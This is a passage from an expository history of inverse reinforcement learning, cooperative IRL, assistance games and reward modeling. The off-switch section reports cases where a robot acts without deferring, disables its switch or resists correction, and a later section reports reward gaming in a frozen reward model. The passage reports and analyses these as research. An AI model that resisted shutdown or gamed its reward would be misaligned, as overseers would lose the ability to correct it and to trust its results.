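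Finding the best pair of policies for two cooperating agents with different information is usually extremely hard, because each has to allow for everything the other may have seen. In a CIRL game, the only private information is the reward parameter θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to prove their first theorem, which turns the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker. We can picture this decision-maker as a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step she tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule with an action for every possible θ, such as "make tea if you prefer tea, and coffee if you prefer coffee". The POMDP's hidden state is the pair of the game's state s and θ, so the number of hidden states is only the number of game states times the number of possible values of θ.

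The coordinator has seen exactly what the robot has seen, so they have the same belief about θ. The best action in a POMDP depends only on the current belief, so some optimal pair of policies depends only on the state, the robot's belief and, for the human, θ. The robot therefore doesn't need to store the history behind its belief. The human can work out what the robot believes, and so can predict how each of her actions will change that belief.

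Calling a pair of policies "optimal", one for the human and one for the robot, assumes that the two players agreed on it in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can program a person to follow her policy, and they left the question of how two independent players come to understand each other to later work.

### Paperclips and staples

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models apprenticeship learning as a two-phase CIRL game in which the robot first learns and then acts alone. In the paper's example, the human wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. We can assume the robot starts out treating all values of θ as equally likely. The human first makes two items of her choice. The robot sees them and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

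Suppose she acts as though she were alone, which the paper calls "demonstration by expert". She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above, and has no reason to make one of each unless θ is exactly 0.5. If the robot sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. It should then act as if θ were the mean of its belief, 0.25, according to the second theorem, which extends Ramachandran and Amir's result about acting on an average reward function. At that value, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and the mixed batch 50, so the robot makes 90 staples.

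Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that classic inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best response to a human who acts as if the robot were not there. This result let them describe the older algorithms as ways of updating the robot's belief, each suited to a different fixed human policy. The algorithms of 2000 and 2004 assume a perfect expert, while those of Ramachandran and Amir and of Ziebart and colleagues assume a noisy one.

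But the human can do better with such a robot. If θ is 0.49, the robot's 90 staples are worth 45.9 to her, while 50 staples and 50 paperclips would be worth 50. She can get the mixed batch by making one staple and one paperclip herself, which the robot takes as a sign that θ is 0.5. Her own two items are then worth 1 instead of 1.02, but the robot's output is worth 4.1 more.

For any θ below 0.5, two staples lead to 92 staples in all, worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51. One of each is at least as good when

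92(1 − θ) ≤ 51, that is, when θ ≥ 41/92.

The same calculation for paperclips gives θ ≤ 51/92, so she should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.446 and 0.554). If the robot learns that she plays this way, its best reply to each of her three moves stays the same, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

The third theorem in "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" is that in some games the human's best response to a robot that expects an expert is to stop behaving like one. In this example, however, doing so raises the total reward, averaged over all values of θ, only from 69 to about 69.3. The example proves that acting as though alone can be the wrong way to teach, but it doesn't show how much reward this usually loses.

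Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to violate the assumption that their demonstrations are optimal. They compared this with other software that failed because users did not behave as its designers had assumed, citing an investigation of accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine.

### Teaching on a grid

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tests whether teaching helps in a larger problem by simulating a robot on a grid. The human steers for the first half of the simulation while the robot watches. The robot then starts again from a random cell and steers itself. The reward is a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each centred on a point that both players know. The robot learns by Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method, so it assumes the demonstration is nearly optimal.

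One simulated human was an expert who simply collected as much reward as she could. The other chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ) · θ − η × ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) is the path's feature totals, φ_θ is the totals the robot would expect on average from someone whose reward weights are θ, and η sets how much reward the teacher will give up to be understood. The formula relies on the central result of Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper, that policies with equal feature expectations have equal value. A robot that assumes its teacher is an expert will try to reproduce the feature totals it has seen, so a good teacher shows it totals close to φ_θ.

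In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the map has two areas of high reward. The expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond its location. The teacher visits both, so the robot learns much more accurately what she values.

They tested 500 random settings of the reward weights with each kind of human and each number of features. The teacher did better on all three measures: how much reward the robot lost by acting on what it had learned, how far its predicted paths were from the right ones, and how far its estimated rewards were from the true ones. On the last two, her advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, presumably because there was less to teach.

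"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also varied how rational the robot expected the human to be. The teacher did best when the robot expected somewhat noisy behaviour. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfection learns less than one that expects some noise, because many reward functions have the same best path and the teacher can't show which of them is hers.

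The humans in the experiment were all programs that knew the robot's learning algorithm. The experiment shows that a robot designed to learn from expert demonstrations can learn more from a teacher who deliberately breaks its assumptions. Real people may be less skilful teachers than these programs.

### What the references show

The 26 references in "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" include the founding texts of both strands about behaviour: Russell's 1998 abstract, Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, and Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took their account of inverse reinforcement learning from the 2000 paper and derived the teacher's formula from the 2004 one. They also extended Ramachandran and Amir's theorem and had the robot run Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm. Russell and Abbeel were also co-authors, which makes this an especially clear case of inheritance.

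"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" has 26 references, none of them to work on utility elicitation. It cites Craig Boutilier, but only for a 1999 paper on coordination, the problem of how players who share a goal settle on the same plan when several are equally good.

Boutilier's 2002 model of an interview would have been relevant, because it is also a POMDP whose hidden state includes what someone wants. But Boutilier's user only supplies answers. She cannot choose an answer for its effect on the program, and her answers change nothing in the world, whereas making coffee produces a cup of coffee and also reveals something about the person who made it. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) points out that methods for learning from people's preferences are CIRL games of a special kind, in which human actions only inform the machine, and the same could be said of Boutilier's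 interview.

The resemblance does not show that anyone borrowed from him. A POMDP is the standard tool for choosing actions when some facts are hidden, so researchers who thought of a goal as hidden would probably have used one anyway. The 2016 paper also cites a closer precedent.

### An assistant that guesses the goal

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) described what they called a hidden-goal MDP, in which an assistant watches a user, cannot see her goal, and takes turns with her to help her reach it. Fern and colleagues had published a similar model under the same title in 2007, well before CIRL.

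One of their test cases was a computer user looking for a folder. The assistant guessed the folder from the ones she had opened so far and offered her shortcuts. It did well compared with a program other researchers had designed specifically for this task. In two game-like environments, the assistant substantially reduced the work human subjects had to do.

Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best assistant is as hard in the worst case as solving POMDPs in general, even when the result of every action is certain. In the hardest cases, which are unusual, the user's actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late. They therefore also studied a simpler problem, in which the assistant tries to do each step for the user before she does it herself. She accepts only the help that suits her, and useless help does no harm. In this problem, an assistant that looks one step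 ahead does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. Its expected shortfall is at most the entropy of the goal distribution. With eight equally likely goals, the entropy is 3 bits, so the assistant misses at most three useful steps on average, however long the task is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the hidden-goal MDP as a special case of CIRL, but pointed to one large difference. Fern and colleagues treat the user as part of the environment. Her policy is fixed, though not necessarily good, and the assistant may have to learn it. She cannot adapt it to how the assistant will interpret her actions, so she has no reason to teach the assistant.

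### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design*, also by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, soon applied the ideas behind CIRL to engineers who write reward functions. In its example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on ground with only dirt and grass. The robot later comes to lava, to which her reward function gives an arbitrary value, and drives through it.

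They assumed that Alice is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour in the place where she tests it. If w* stands for the weights she really wants and w for those she writes,

P(w | w*) is proportional to exp(β × w* · φ_w),

where φ_w is the average feature totals of a robot that follows w in the test environment, and β measures how good Alice is at the job. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work back from w to w*. This is the noisy-choice model again, but Alice chooses among reward functions where the courier chose among roads.

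The calculation is difficult because the robot has to compare the reward function Alice wrote with every one she could have written, and it must solve a separate planning problem for each. One shortcut is to sample some of the alternatives. Another is to reuse maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning directly. The robot works out how it would behave under Alice's reward function in the test environment, treats this behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and infers the reward from those demonstrations.

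Ng and Russell had treated it as a defect that many reward functions explain the same behaviour, but here that fact is useful. Alice's tests contained no lava, so her robot would have behaved identically in them whether lava was worth −100, 0 or 5. Her reward function is therefore no evidence about which of these values she meant, and a robot that accounts for this will remain uncertain about the value of lava.

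That knowledge alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. If the robot initially assigns equal probability to lava being good or bad, lava's average value is zero, and a robot that maximises average reward will drive across it whenever that route is shorter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan cautiously instead, avoiding places whose value is uncertain.

In their simulations, robots of this kind entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. They also coped better when two sensors that had always agreed in testing gave different readings for lava, one matching the target and the other matching grass. A harder version had no feature for lava, only 50 raw measurements of each cell. Inverse reward design still worked well when Alice fitted her reward function to these measurements. It did worse when she first trained a program to classify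 terrain as dirt, grass or target, and based her reward function on these labels. The labels are not a weighted sum of the measurements, so the robot had more difficulty finding a reward function that would produce the same behaviour as Alice's, and working out how uncertain to be about it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid a giant pot of gold. They expected to solve this by having the robot ask the designer follow-up questions, chosen based on what it was unsure about. Chajewska and Boutilier had worked on how to choose such questions more than a decade earlier, but the paper cites neither of them.

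### From two recipes to 10⁴⁰⁰ houses

The 2016 theorem made CIRL games easier to solve in principle, but it left the coordinator with a vast number of rules to choose from. Suppose a human and a robot are cooking together. Each can add one of two ingredients or do nothing, and the human has one of six recipes in mind. A rule assigns the human one of the three actions for each recipe, so there are 3⁶, or 729, rules. With the robot's three actions, the coordinator has 2,187 choices at every step.

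Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced this to three in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm plans backwards from the end of the game, so at each step the robot's response to any human action has already been calculated. It then calculates the best action for a human with each recipe and ignores every other rule. With three recipes, it took 0.11 seconds, compared with 395 seconds for the standard method. With four, the standard method ran out of memory. The algorithm also works for humans who choose noisily.

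Malik and colleagues could now compare CIRL with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on larger problems. In one, the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and both need meat and bread. If she acts as though alone, she may begin with an ingredient that fits either recipe, so the robot can't tell which dish she wants. In the CIRL solution, she adds tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste time if she were alone, but here the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich, because she would have added tomatoes for soup. Pairs using CIRL always made the right dish, while pairs using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time.

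These games, which researchers now usually call assistance games, were still small. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace such games to both Fern and colleagues and the CIRL paper. They trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft with around 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant gains a point for each correct block and loses one for each wrong block. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because an assistant that does not know the goal mostly loses points by acting.

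Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm infers the goal separately from choosing what to do. One part of a neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, another predicts the human's next action, and a search over possible futures uses both predictions to choose the assistant's actions. They compared this assistant with two others. One had learned to predict a builder's next action, much as code-completion programs predict the next piece of code. The other had the same training and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. The figures come from tests with a simulated human.

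| Assistant | Actions by the human | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| Assistance game | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated the assistance-game program's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7, and a human expert's at 4.0. They particularly liked how the program learned from corrections. For example, if it built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it would remove others.

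To get this far, Laidlaw and colleagues gave up part of what CIRL had added, because their training did not include a human who changes her strategy to suit the assistant. They first built a fixed model of the human by combining imitation of five real players with planning, and then trained the best assistant for that model. The human was again part of the environment, as in Fern and colleagues' model. Real players could still teach the assistant by correcting it.

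Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that developers could train language models in the same way, with chat messages as the actions and a hidden task as the goal. Training a model to satisfy a user over a whole conversation would give it an incentive to ask what she meant. So far this is a proposal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* instead describes an assistant that writes only the obvious part of a text or program and stops where the user would have a real choice to make. It does not try to infer what she wants.

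### When people do not mean to teach

A robot that expects to be taught reads more into a person's actions than one that does not. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show with a toy example how much this can matter. A human and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. She wants either a wide shape, which needs both blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. The robot gives the wide shape a probability b. If she wants it, she must put her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, either position will do, and a robot that thinks she acts as though alone expects her to choose the side half the time. After she puts a block there, its probability for the wide shape is therefore

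b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

If b is 0.2, the result is one third, so the robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely and puts its block on top, which ruins the wide one. If she had put her own block on top, she would have ruled out the wide shape herself. Whenever b is below one third, she cannot get the wide shape whatever she does, and assuming she is more rational does not help.

A robot that expects to be taught reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have put her block on top, to leave no doubt. It therefore takes a block at the side as proof that she wants the wide shape. Both shapes can now be built whatever the robot believed at first, and signalling does not reduce her reward. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that in games with this property, a single round of such reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies, and that a computer can find the pair quickly.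 Their proof does not apply to games where a signal reduces the reward or fits several goals.

They also answer an older objection, that robots that expect teaching are too sensitive to whether people mean to teach. They argue that such a robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives people more control. The example supports this for people who know the code, but the objection still applies to everyone else. Suppose that 20 percent of users want the wide shape and the rest want the tall one, that both robots know this, and that nobody is trying to teach. The robot that expects no teaching always builds the tall shape and is right 80 percent of the time. The robot that expects teaching misreads half of those who want the tall shape, so it is right only 60 percent of the time. If everyone does teach, the robot that expects teaching is always right, while the other is still right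 80 percent of the time.

There is little evidence on which assumption fits people better. Malik and colleagues found some signs in a small pilot study that people do teach when they work with a robot, but they called this evidence very preliminary. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described the trade-off more generally. In a maze where only the robot's later behaviour matters, a person could ignore the maze and use her left and right turns as a binary code for her whole reward function. She could then tell the robot almost anything, but if the robot used a slightly different code, it might do the opposite of what she wanted. Ordinary demonstrations carry less information, but they depend only on people being able to do roughly what they want.

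CIRL also assumes that the human knows θ from the start. Hadfield-Menell agreed that this is doubtful, and pointed to later work with Lawrence Chan in which the human has to find out what she likes. If someone has never tried tea or coffee, her first choice is weak evidence of her taste, and a robot that always brought her the same drink afterwards would be mistaken.

### Whether the robot will let itself be stopped

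*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by the four researchers who introduced CIRL, argues that a robot that is unsure what its user wants has a reason to let her switch it off, because her decision is evidence about what she wants. Much of the interest in CIRL among alignment researchers comes from this argument.

Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Letting the user decide is worth 6 if she always decides correctly, and 6 − 10e if she decides wrongly with probability e. The robot therefore does better to act without asking her if she is wrong more than 40 percent of the time. Now suppose the robot is 95 percent sure the action is good. Acting at once is worth 9 and letting her decide is worth 9.5 − 10e, so the robot does better to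 act without asking if she is wrong more than 5 percent of the time.

The argument therefore needs a robot that is uncertain enough and a human who is rational enough. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the human sends the robot a signal about her preferences. The robot never ignores a fully rational human, but if her rationality is limited, she keeps control only if the robot remains uncertain. The model also assumes that both sides know the robot's starting probabilities, which is unlikely in practice.

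*The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts two further difficulties. *The Off-Switch Game* itself noted that if the robot can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and only then decide. Ryan Carey objected that a robot with wrong starting assumptions about people's values or rationality may resist correction even inside a CIRL game.

Carey's objection is hard to answer, because no amount of teaching can make the robot learn a reward function to which it assigns zero probability. Hadfield-Menell told the AXRP podcast that missing features cause many failures, and gave the example of a social network that measures how much people use it but not how much they regret doing so. He regards assistance games mainly as a tool for analysis, and did not think that building current systems as solutions to them would by itself meaningfully reduce the risk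 of catastrophe. He thought the methods then available could not keep track of the right kinds of uncertainty in a system powerful enough to be dangerous.

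## What did reward modeling take from the older work?

Assistance games are still mostly a research topic, but reward modeling, a simpler way of learning what people want, has become standard in training language models. People judge examples of a system's behaviour, a model learns to predict their judgements, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the predictions as its reward. Paul Christiano led the 2017 work that first made this practical for deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. He also compared one of his ideas in detail with Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm, so his work is a good place to look for a link between the old methods and the new.

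### A classifier as the reward

The comparison appears in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post from Christiano's blog on AI control. Christiano proposed training a program, Arthur, to imitate a human expert, Hugh. A second program, Eva, learns to tell the two apart, and Arthur learns to behave in ways that Eva classifies as Hugh's.

Eva corresponds to the step in the 2004 loop that finds the weights under which the expert is furthest ahead of every policy so far, and Arthur to the step that computes the best policy for those weights. Christiano called the correspondence "essentially perfect". He preferred the less loaded word "classifier" to Abbeel and Ng's "reward function", though he thought both names were reasonable. In the first round of the courier example, a ride's score is 0.8 times its speed minus 0.6 times its jolts. The algorithm works the same way whether we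 read this score as how much the courier would like the ride or as how much the ride resembles his rather than a random rider's.

Christiano attributed the main differences to two simplifying assumptions in the 2004 paper. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, so Eva needs to consider only weighted sums. They also assumed that the learner can maximise any such reward as well as the expert can, which guarantees that Arthur can eventually fool Eva.

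He was more interested in learners that cannot match the expert. In his example, a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the program can't learn to do. Suppose the program has already matched the person's score. The star is then the only difference left, so the widest margin comes from putting all the weight on stars and none on points. A program trained on that reward may end up with very few points, although it could score as well as the person. (A designer who looked through the whole list of policies, as Abbeel and Ng proposed, could still pick the earlier, better one.)

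Christiano suggested that the person find out what Eva has learned, stop collecting stars, and let Eva train again. The human in CIRL also changes her behaviour to help the machine, but she does it to show what she wants, while Hugh does it to give Arthur something to copy.

Christiano concluded that the 2004 algorithm is a form of imitation, even though it uses rewards. It will never do better than the expert, and it reproduces every quirk of the expert's that the features can measure. Learning from people's judgements avoids this limit, because people can often recognise a better performance than they could give themselves.

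### Learning from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach exactly such behaviour. Anyone can see whether a simulated one-legged robot has done a backflip, but nobody can easily show it how to move its joints. Their system runs three processes at once:

1. A policy acts in a game or simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
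2. A person watches pairs of clips of this behaviour, each one or two seconds long. She picks the better clip, calls a tie, or declines to compare them, in which case the system discards the pair.
3. A neural network, the reward model, adjusts the reward it predicts for each step to fit her answers so far.

The third process needs a formula that connects rewards with answers. If T₁ and T₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips,

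P(she prefers clip 1) = exp(T₁) ÷ [exp(T₁) + exp(T₂)].

This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Elo ratings in chess work similarly: the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. The reward model is trained to minimise

loss = −(sum over comparisons of [μ₁ × ln P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ × ln P(clip 2 preferred)]),

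where μ is 1 for the clip she chose and 0 for the other, or ½ for each if she called a tie.

Suppose a reward model for the boat race gives a total of 2 to a clip of the boat circling the lagoon and 1 to a clip of it heading for the finishing line. It predicts with 73 percent probability that a person will prefer the circling. If she prefers the other clip, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. Training moves both totals in proportion to the probability the model gave to the clip she rejected. With a step size of 1, the total for circling falls by 0.73 to 1.27, and the total for racing rises by the same amount to 1.73. The model now gives her answer a probability of 61 percent, and the loss falls to 0.49. If she had preferred the circling, as predicted, each total would have moved by only 0.27.

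People also make slips even when the right answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10 percent of answers are random. This keeps the predicted probability of each answer between 5 and 95 percent, so one slip adds at most about 3 to the loss.

Comparisons can reveal things about rewards that behaviour cannot. The woman in the two rooms had a true reward of 0 in room A and 1 in room B, but a shaped reward function that gave her 0 for every step of her normal routine explained her behaviour equally well. Suppose we show her two clips of that routine. The first has two steps in B, and the second has a step in A followed by a step in B. The true rewards total 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that she will prefer the first 73 percent of the time. The shaped rewards total 0 for both, so under them the formula predicts an even split.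 Her answers can therefore distinguish two reward functions that no record of her behaviour in those rooms could distinguish. Some ambiguity remains, because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the predictions when the clips are equally long.

Learning a reward from clips works only if the person judging a clip considers what happens in it and ignores how promising things look at the end. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to do this. Even so, in the racing game Enduro, people tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, which amounts to reward shaping. This helped the program do better than one trained by the same kind of algorithm on the game's real score, but the reward model had learned something other than that score.

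### What an hour of feedback could teach

In most of the experiments, Christiano and colleagues hid an existing reward function from the program and used it only to measure the result. Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison. With 700 comparisons, the program did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as one trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as simulated, error-free ones. They were better on one task, in which contractors had instructions to prefer clips where the robot stood upright.

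The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. Training on simulated answers worked nearly as well as training on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong, but never matched it in Space Invaders or Breakout. With human answers, the program failed to get past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

The researchers also taught behaviour for which nobody had a reward function. The one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned from about 1,300 to keep level with the traffic. The researchers gave this feedback themselves, so these results don't show that people outside the team could have taught the same behaviour.

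In the conference version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues estimated that people had given feedback on about 0.1 percent of the program's interactions. They put the cost for an Atari game at about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage and $25 in computing.

When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. Rewards that fit old behaviour may be badly wrong about behaviour the learner has just discovered. Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled trajectories and Abbeel and Ng's loop already refit the reward after each new policy.

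### Reward modeling as a research programme

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed the method as a general way to make agents act as their users intend. Three of them had worked on the 2017 paper. Their proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it.

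Some outcomes are also hard to evaluate. To judge a program that writes fantasy novels, someone would have to read every novel it produced. Leike and colleagues suggested training assistants for simpler jobs, such as summarising the plot or checking the grammar, and then using them to help people judge the novels. They called this recursive reward modeling, because each generation of agents helps people train the next. They left open whether the assistants' errors would accumulate.

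They thought reward gaming might be the method's greatest weakness. In an Atari experiment they describe, researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent's predicted reward kept rising while its actual score fell sharply. In a test of nine games, the learned rewards tracked the true ones well in some, such as BeamRider, and poorly in others, such as Breakout.

Leike and colleagues also applied inverse reinforcement learning to the behaviour of the machine instead of the person. Even with a perfect reward model, an agent may fail to maximise its reward, for instance because it has not explored enough. They defined the resulting gap as the difference between the reward model and the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's behaviour. If the reward model assigns higher reward to finishing the boat race but the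 half-trained boat still circles, the recovered reward function will assign higher reward to circling.

### Two possible ancestors

The 2017 paper has 45 references. The only AI work from before 2005 among them is Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, which Christiano and colleagues cite once, as a method to use when demonstrations are available. They then explain why it does not suit behaviour that is hard to demonstrate. They do not cite Russell's 1998 abstract, any of the early papers on utility elicitation, or Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper, even though Christiano wrote a whole post about that last paper.

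"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) describes its basic approach as the same as that of Riad Akrour and colleagues in papers from 2012 and 2014, and says its way of collecting feedback closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli. These earlier papers belong to preference-based reinforcement learning, which developed around learning from people's ratings and rankings. Fern also worked on the hidden-goal model of assistance.

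In 2017, Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips instead of the whole trajectories that Akrour and colleagues had used. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time. They also departed from Wilson and colleagues, who had tested their method only on simulated answers and assumed that people judge a clip by how close it comes to some ideal policy.

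Reward modeling therefore descends directly from preference-based reinforcement learning, and perhaps indirectly from inverse reinforcement learning. Akrour and colleagues assumed, as Abbeel and Ng had, that the reward is a weighted sum of the expected values of hand-made features. One of the 2012 papers that Christiano and colleagues cite has both "preference-learning" and "inverse reinforcement learning" in its title. These links make some indirect influence likely, but they are much weaker evidence than the shared authors and theorems that connect CIRL to the older papers.

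Reward modeling and inverse reinforcement learning both use the softmax rule, but this does not show that one took it from the other, since each could have taken it from psychology and statistics. Bradley–Terry is the softmax rule for two options, and Ramachandran and Amir's noisy expert also follows the softmax. Christiano and colleagues cite Bradley and Terry, along with the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard, but do not cite Ramachandran and Amir.

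Christiano and colleagues also wrote that their work could be seen as an instance of CIRL in which the human can only state preferences. This is an after-the-fact interpretation, since they use none of the CIRL paper's theorems or algorithms.

Leike and colleagues credit the older work more fully. They cite Russell's 1998 abstract and the papers of 2000 and 2004 for the idea of communicating intentions through demonstrations, and the 1999 paper on shaping for hints that a user might build into a reward. They name Dewey's paper as the first formal treatment of the alignment problem and list a 1994 paper by Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld among the informal treatments. They regard inverse reinforcement learning as one kind of reward modeling, in which the feedback is behaviour. They fault it for degeneracy and for the inefficiency of expressing a wish by acting it out. That inefficiency had motivated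 CIRL.

They also had objections to CIRL. The theory assumes that a user can observe her own reward function, but if she could, she could simply write it down for the robot. Still, they wrote that two of CIRL's insights motivated their own programme: an agent can maximise a reward that nobody states at every step, and a central problem is how people can communicate their intentions efficiently. So by 2018 the older work was contributing reasons and vocabulary to reward modeling, but the working algorithm still came mainly from research on preferences.

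Later researchers have given different accounts of how these methods are related. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes some preference-based methods as an alternative to classical inverse reinforcement learning, because they infer rewards from comparisons instead of plain trajectories. The paper adapts algorithms from both literatures to learn what values mean in a particular setting and how much weight each agent gives them.

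### What stayed and what went

Reward modeling kept the older work's two-step plan of inferring a reward function and then optimising it. Ng and Russell had already made a case for learning a reward function. Leike and colleagues add that a separate reward model lets designers check what an agent is aiming for and switch to a better learning algorithm without asking people the same questions again.

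The most obvious thing reward modeling dropped was the need for an expert. Abbeel and Ng needed someone who could drive, while Christiano and colleagues needed only someone who could tell good driving from bad. Reward modeling also dropped the need for a known environment. The 2004 algorithm started with the transition probabilities, while the 2017 policy learned by trial and error in a simulator without being given them.

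Reward modeling also dropped hand-made features. Abbeel and Ng had chosen 15 of them for their highway driving experiment. For Atari games, the 2017 reward model received only the last four frames as images, with the score blacked out so that it could not get the reward directly from the score. Work on inverse reinforcement learning was moving in the same direction. In 2016 Abbeel and two colleagues published Guided Cost Learning, a method that fits a flexible, nonlinear reward while improving the policy.

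The 2004 guarantee relied on the reward being a weighted sum of features, so it no longer applied once reward modeling gave up features. Nobody had a comparable theorem for a reward that a deep network computes from pixels. In 2018 Leike and colleagues described a "dire lack" of such guarantees for deep networks.

### Language models as inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers now often describe language model training in the terms of inverse reinforcement learning. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat writing as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the new state is the longer text. Everything except the reward is known, as Abbeel and Ng assumed in 2004. Reward modeling in games had given up the assumption of a known environment, but it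 holds for text.

Sun and van der Schaar write that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard use of reward modeling in language models, can be viewed as inverse reinforcement learning because it infers an objective from human data. This mostly gives RLHF a new name. The reward model still learns from comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss, and their table of methods lists RLHF under preference-based reinforcement learning, in a separate row from inverse reinforcement learning. A definition of inverse reinforcement learning broad enough to include RLHF would also include Boutilier's elicitation interviews.

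In other cases the older mathematics does real work. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, rearranged the Bellman equation so that the reward becomes the unknown:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the next state).

For a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning researchers had already used this fact to fit demonstrations. Hejna and Sadigh used it to write the reward in terms of Q in the Bradley–Terry formula, which let them learn Q directly from comparisons without a separate reward model.

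If a whole answer counts as a single action, their method gives the same implicit reward as direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF that also appeared in 2023. DPO trains a language model π while penalising it for moving away from a reference model π_ref. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy for a reward r satisfies

r(y) = β × ln[π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)] + a constant

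for every answer y to a given prompt. The constant cancels when people compare two answers. With β at 1, suppose the model is twice as likely as the reference to give one answer and half as likely to give another. It then implicitly predicts that people will prefer the first with probability 2/(2 + ½), or 80 percent. Rawat and Rust's warning about rewards made from log-probabilities was that they fit any behaviour and only restate it. DPO escapes this because the comparisons are separate evidence, which the model's implied rewards can fail to fit.

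Reward modeling is closest to the older work when language models learn from demonstrations. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) train a classifier to tell expert answers from the model's own, then reward the model for answers that resemble the experts'. This is almost exactly Christiano's setup with Eva and Arthur. The classifier uses eight features of each answer: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the shares of five topics, and the length.

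Wiliński and colleagues show that the 2004 method is a simpler case of the same approach, in which the learner only has to match the expert's average for each feature. The 2026 classifier also uses the squares and products of the features. A model that writes half its answers very short and half very long may match the experts' average length but will not match their average squared length.

In the main experiment, a small language model learned from 4,000 demonstrations of how to answer adults and children. Another model then judged its answers against those of the original. The win rates leave out ties.

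| Training | Win rate over the original model |
|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 79.0% |
| Copying, then DPO | 82.0% |
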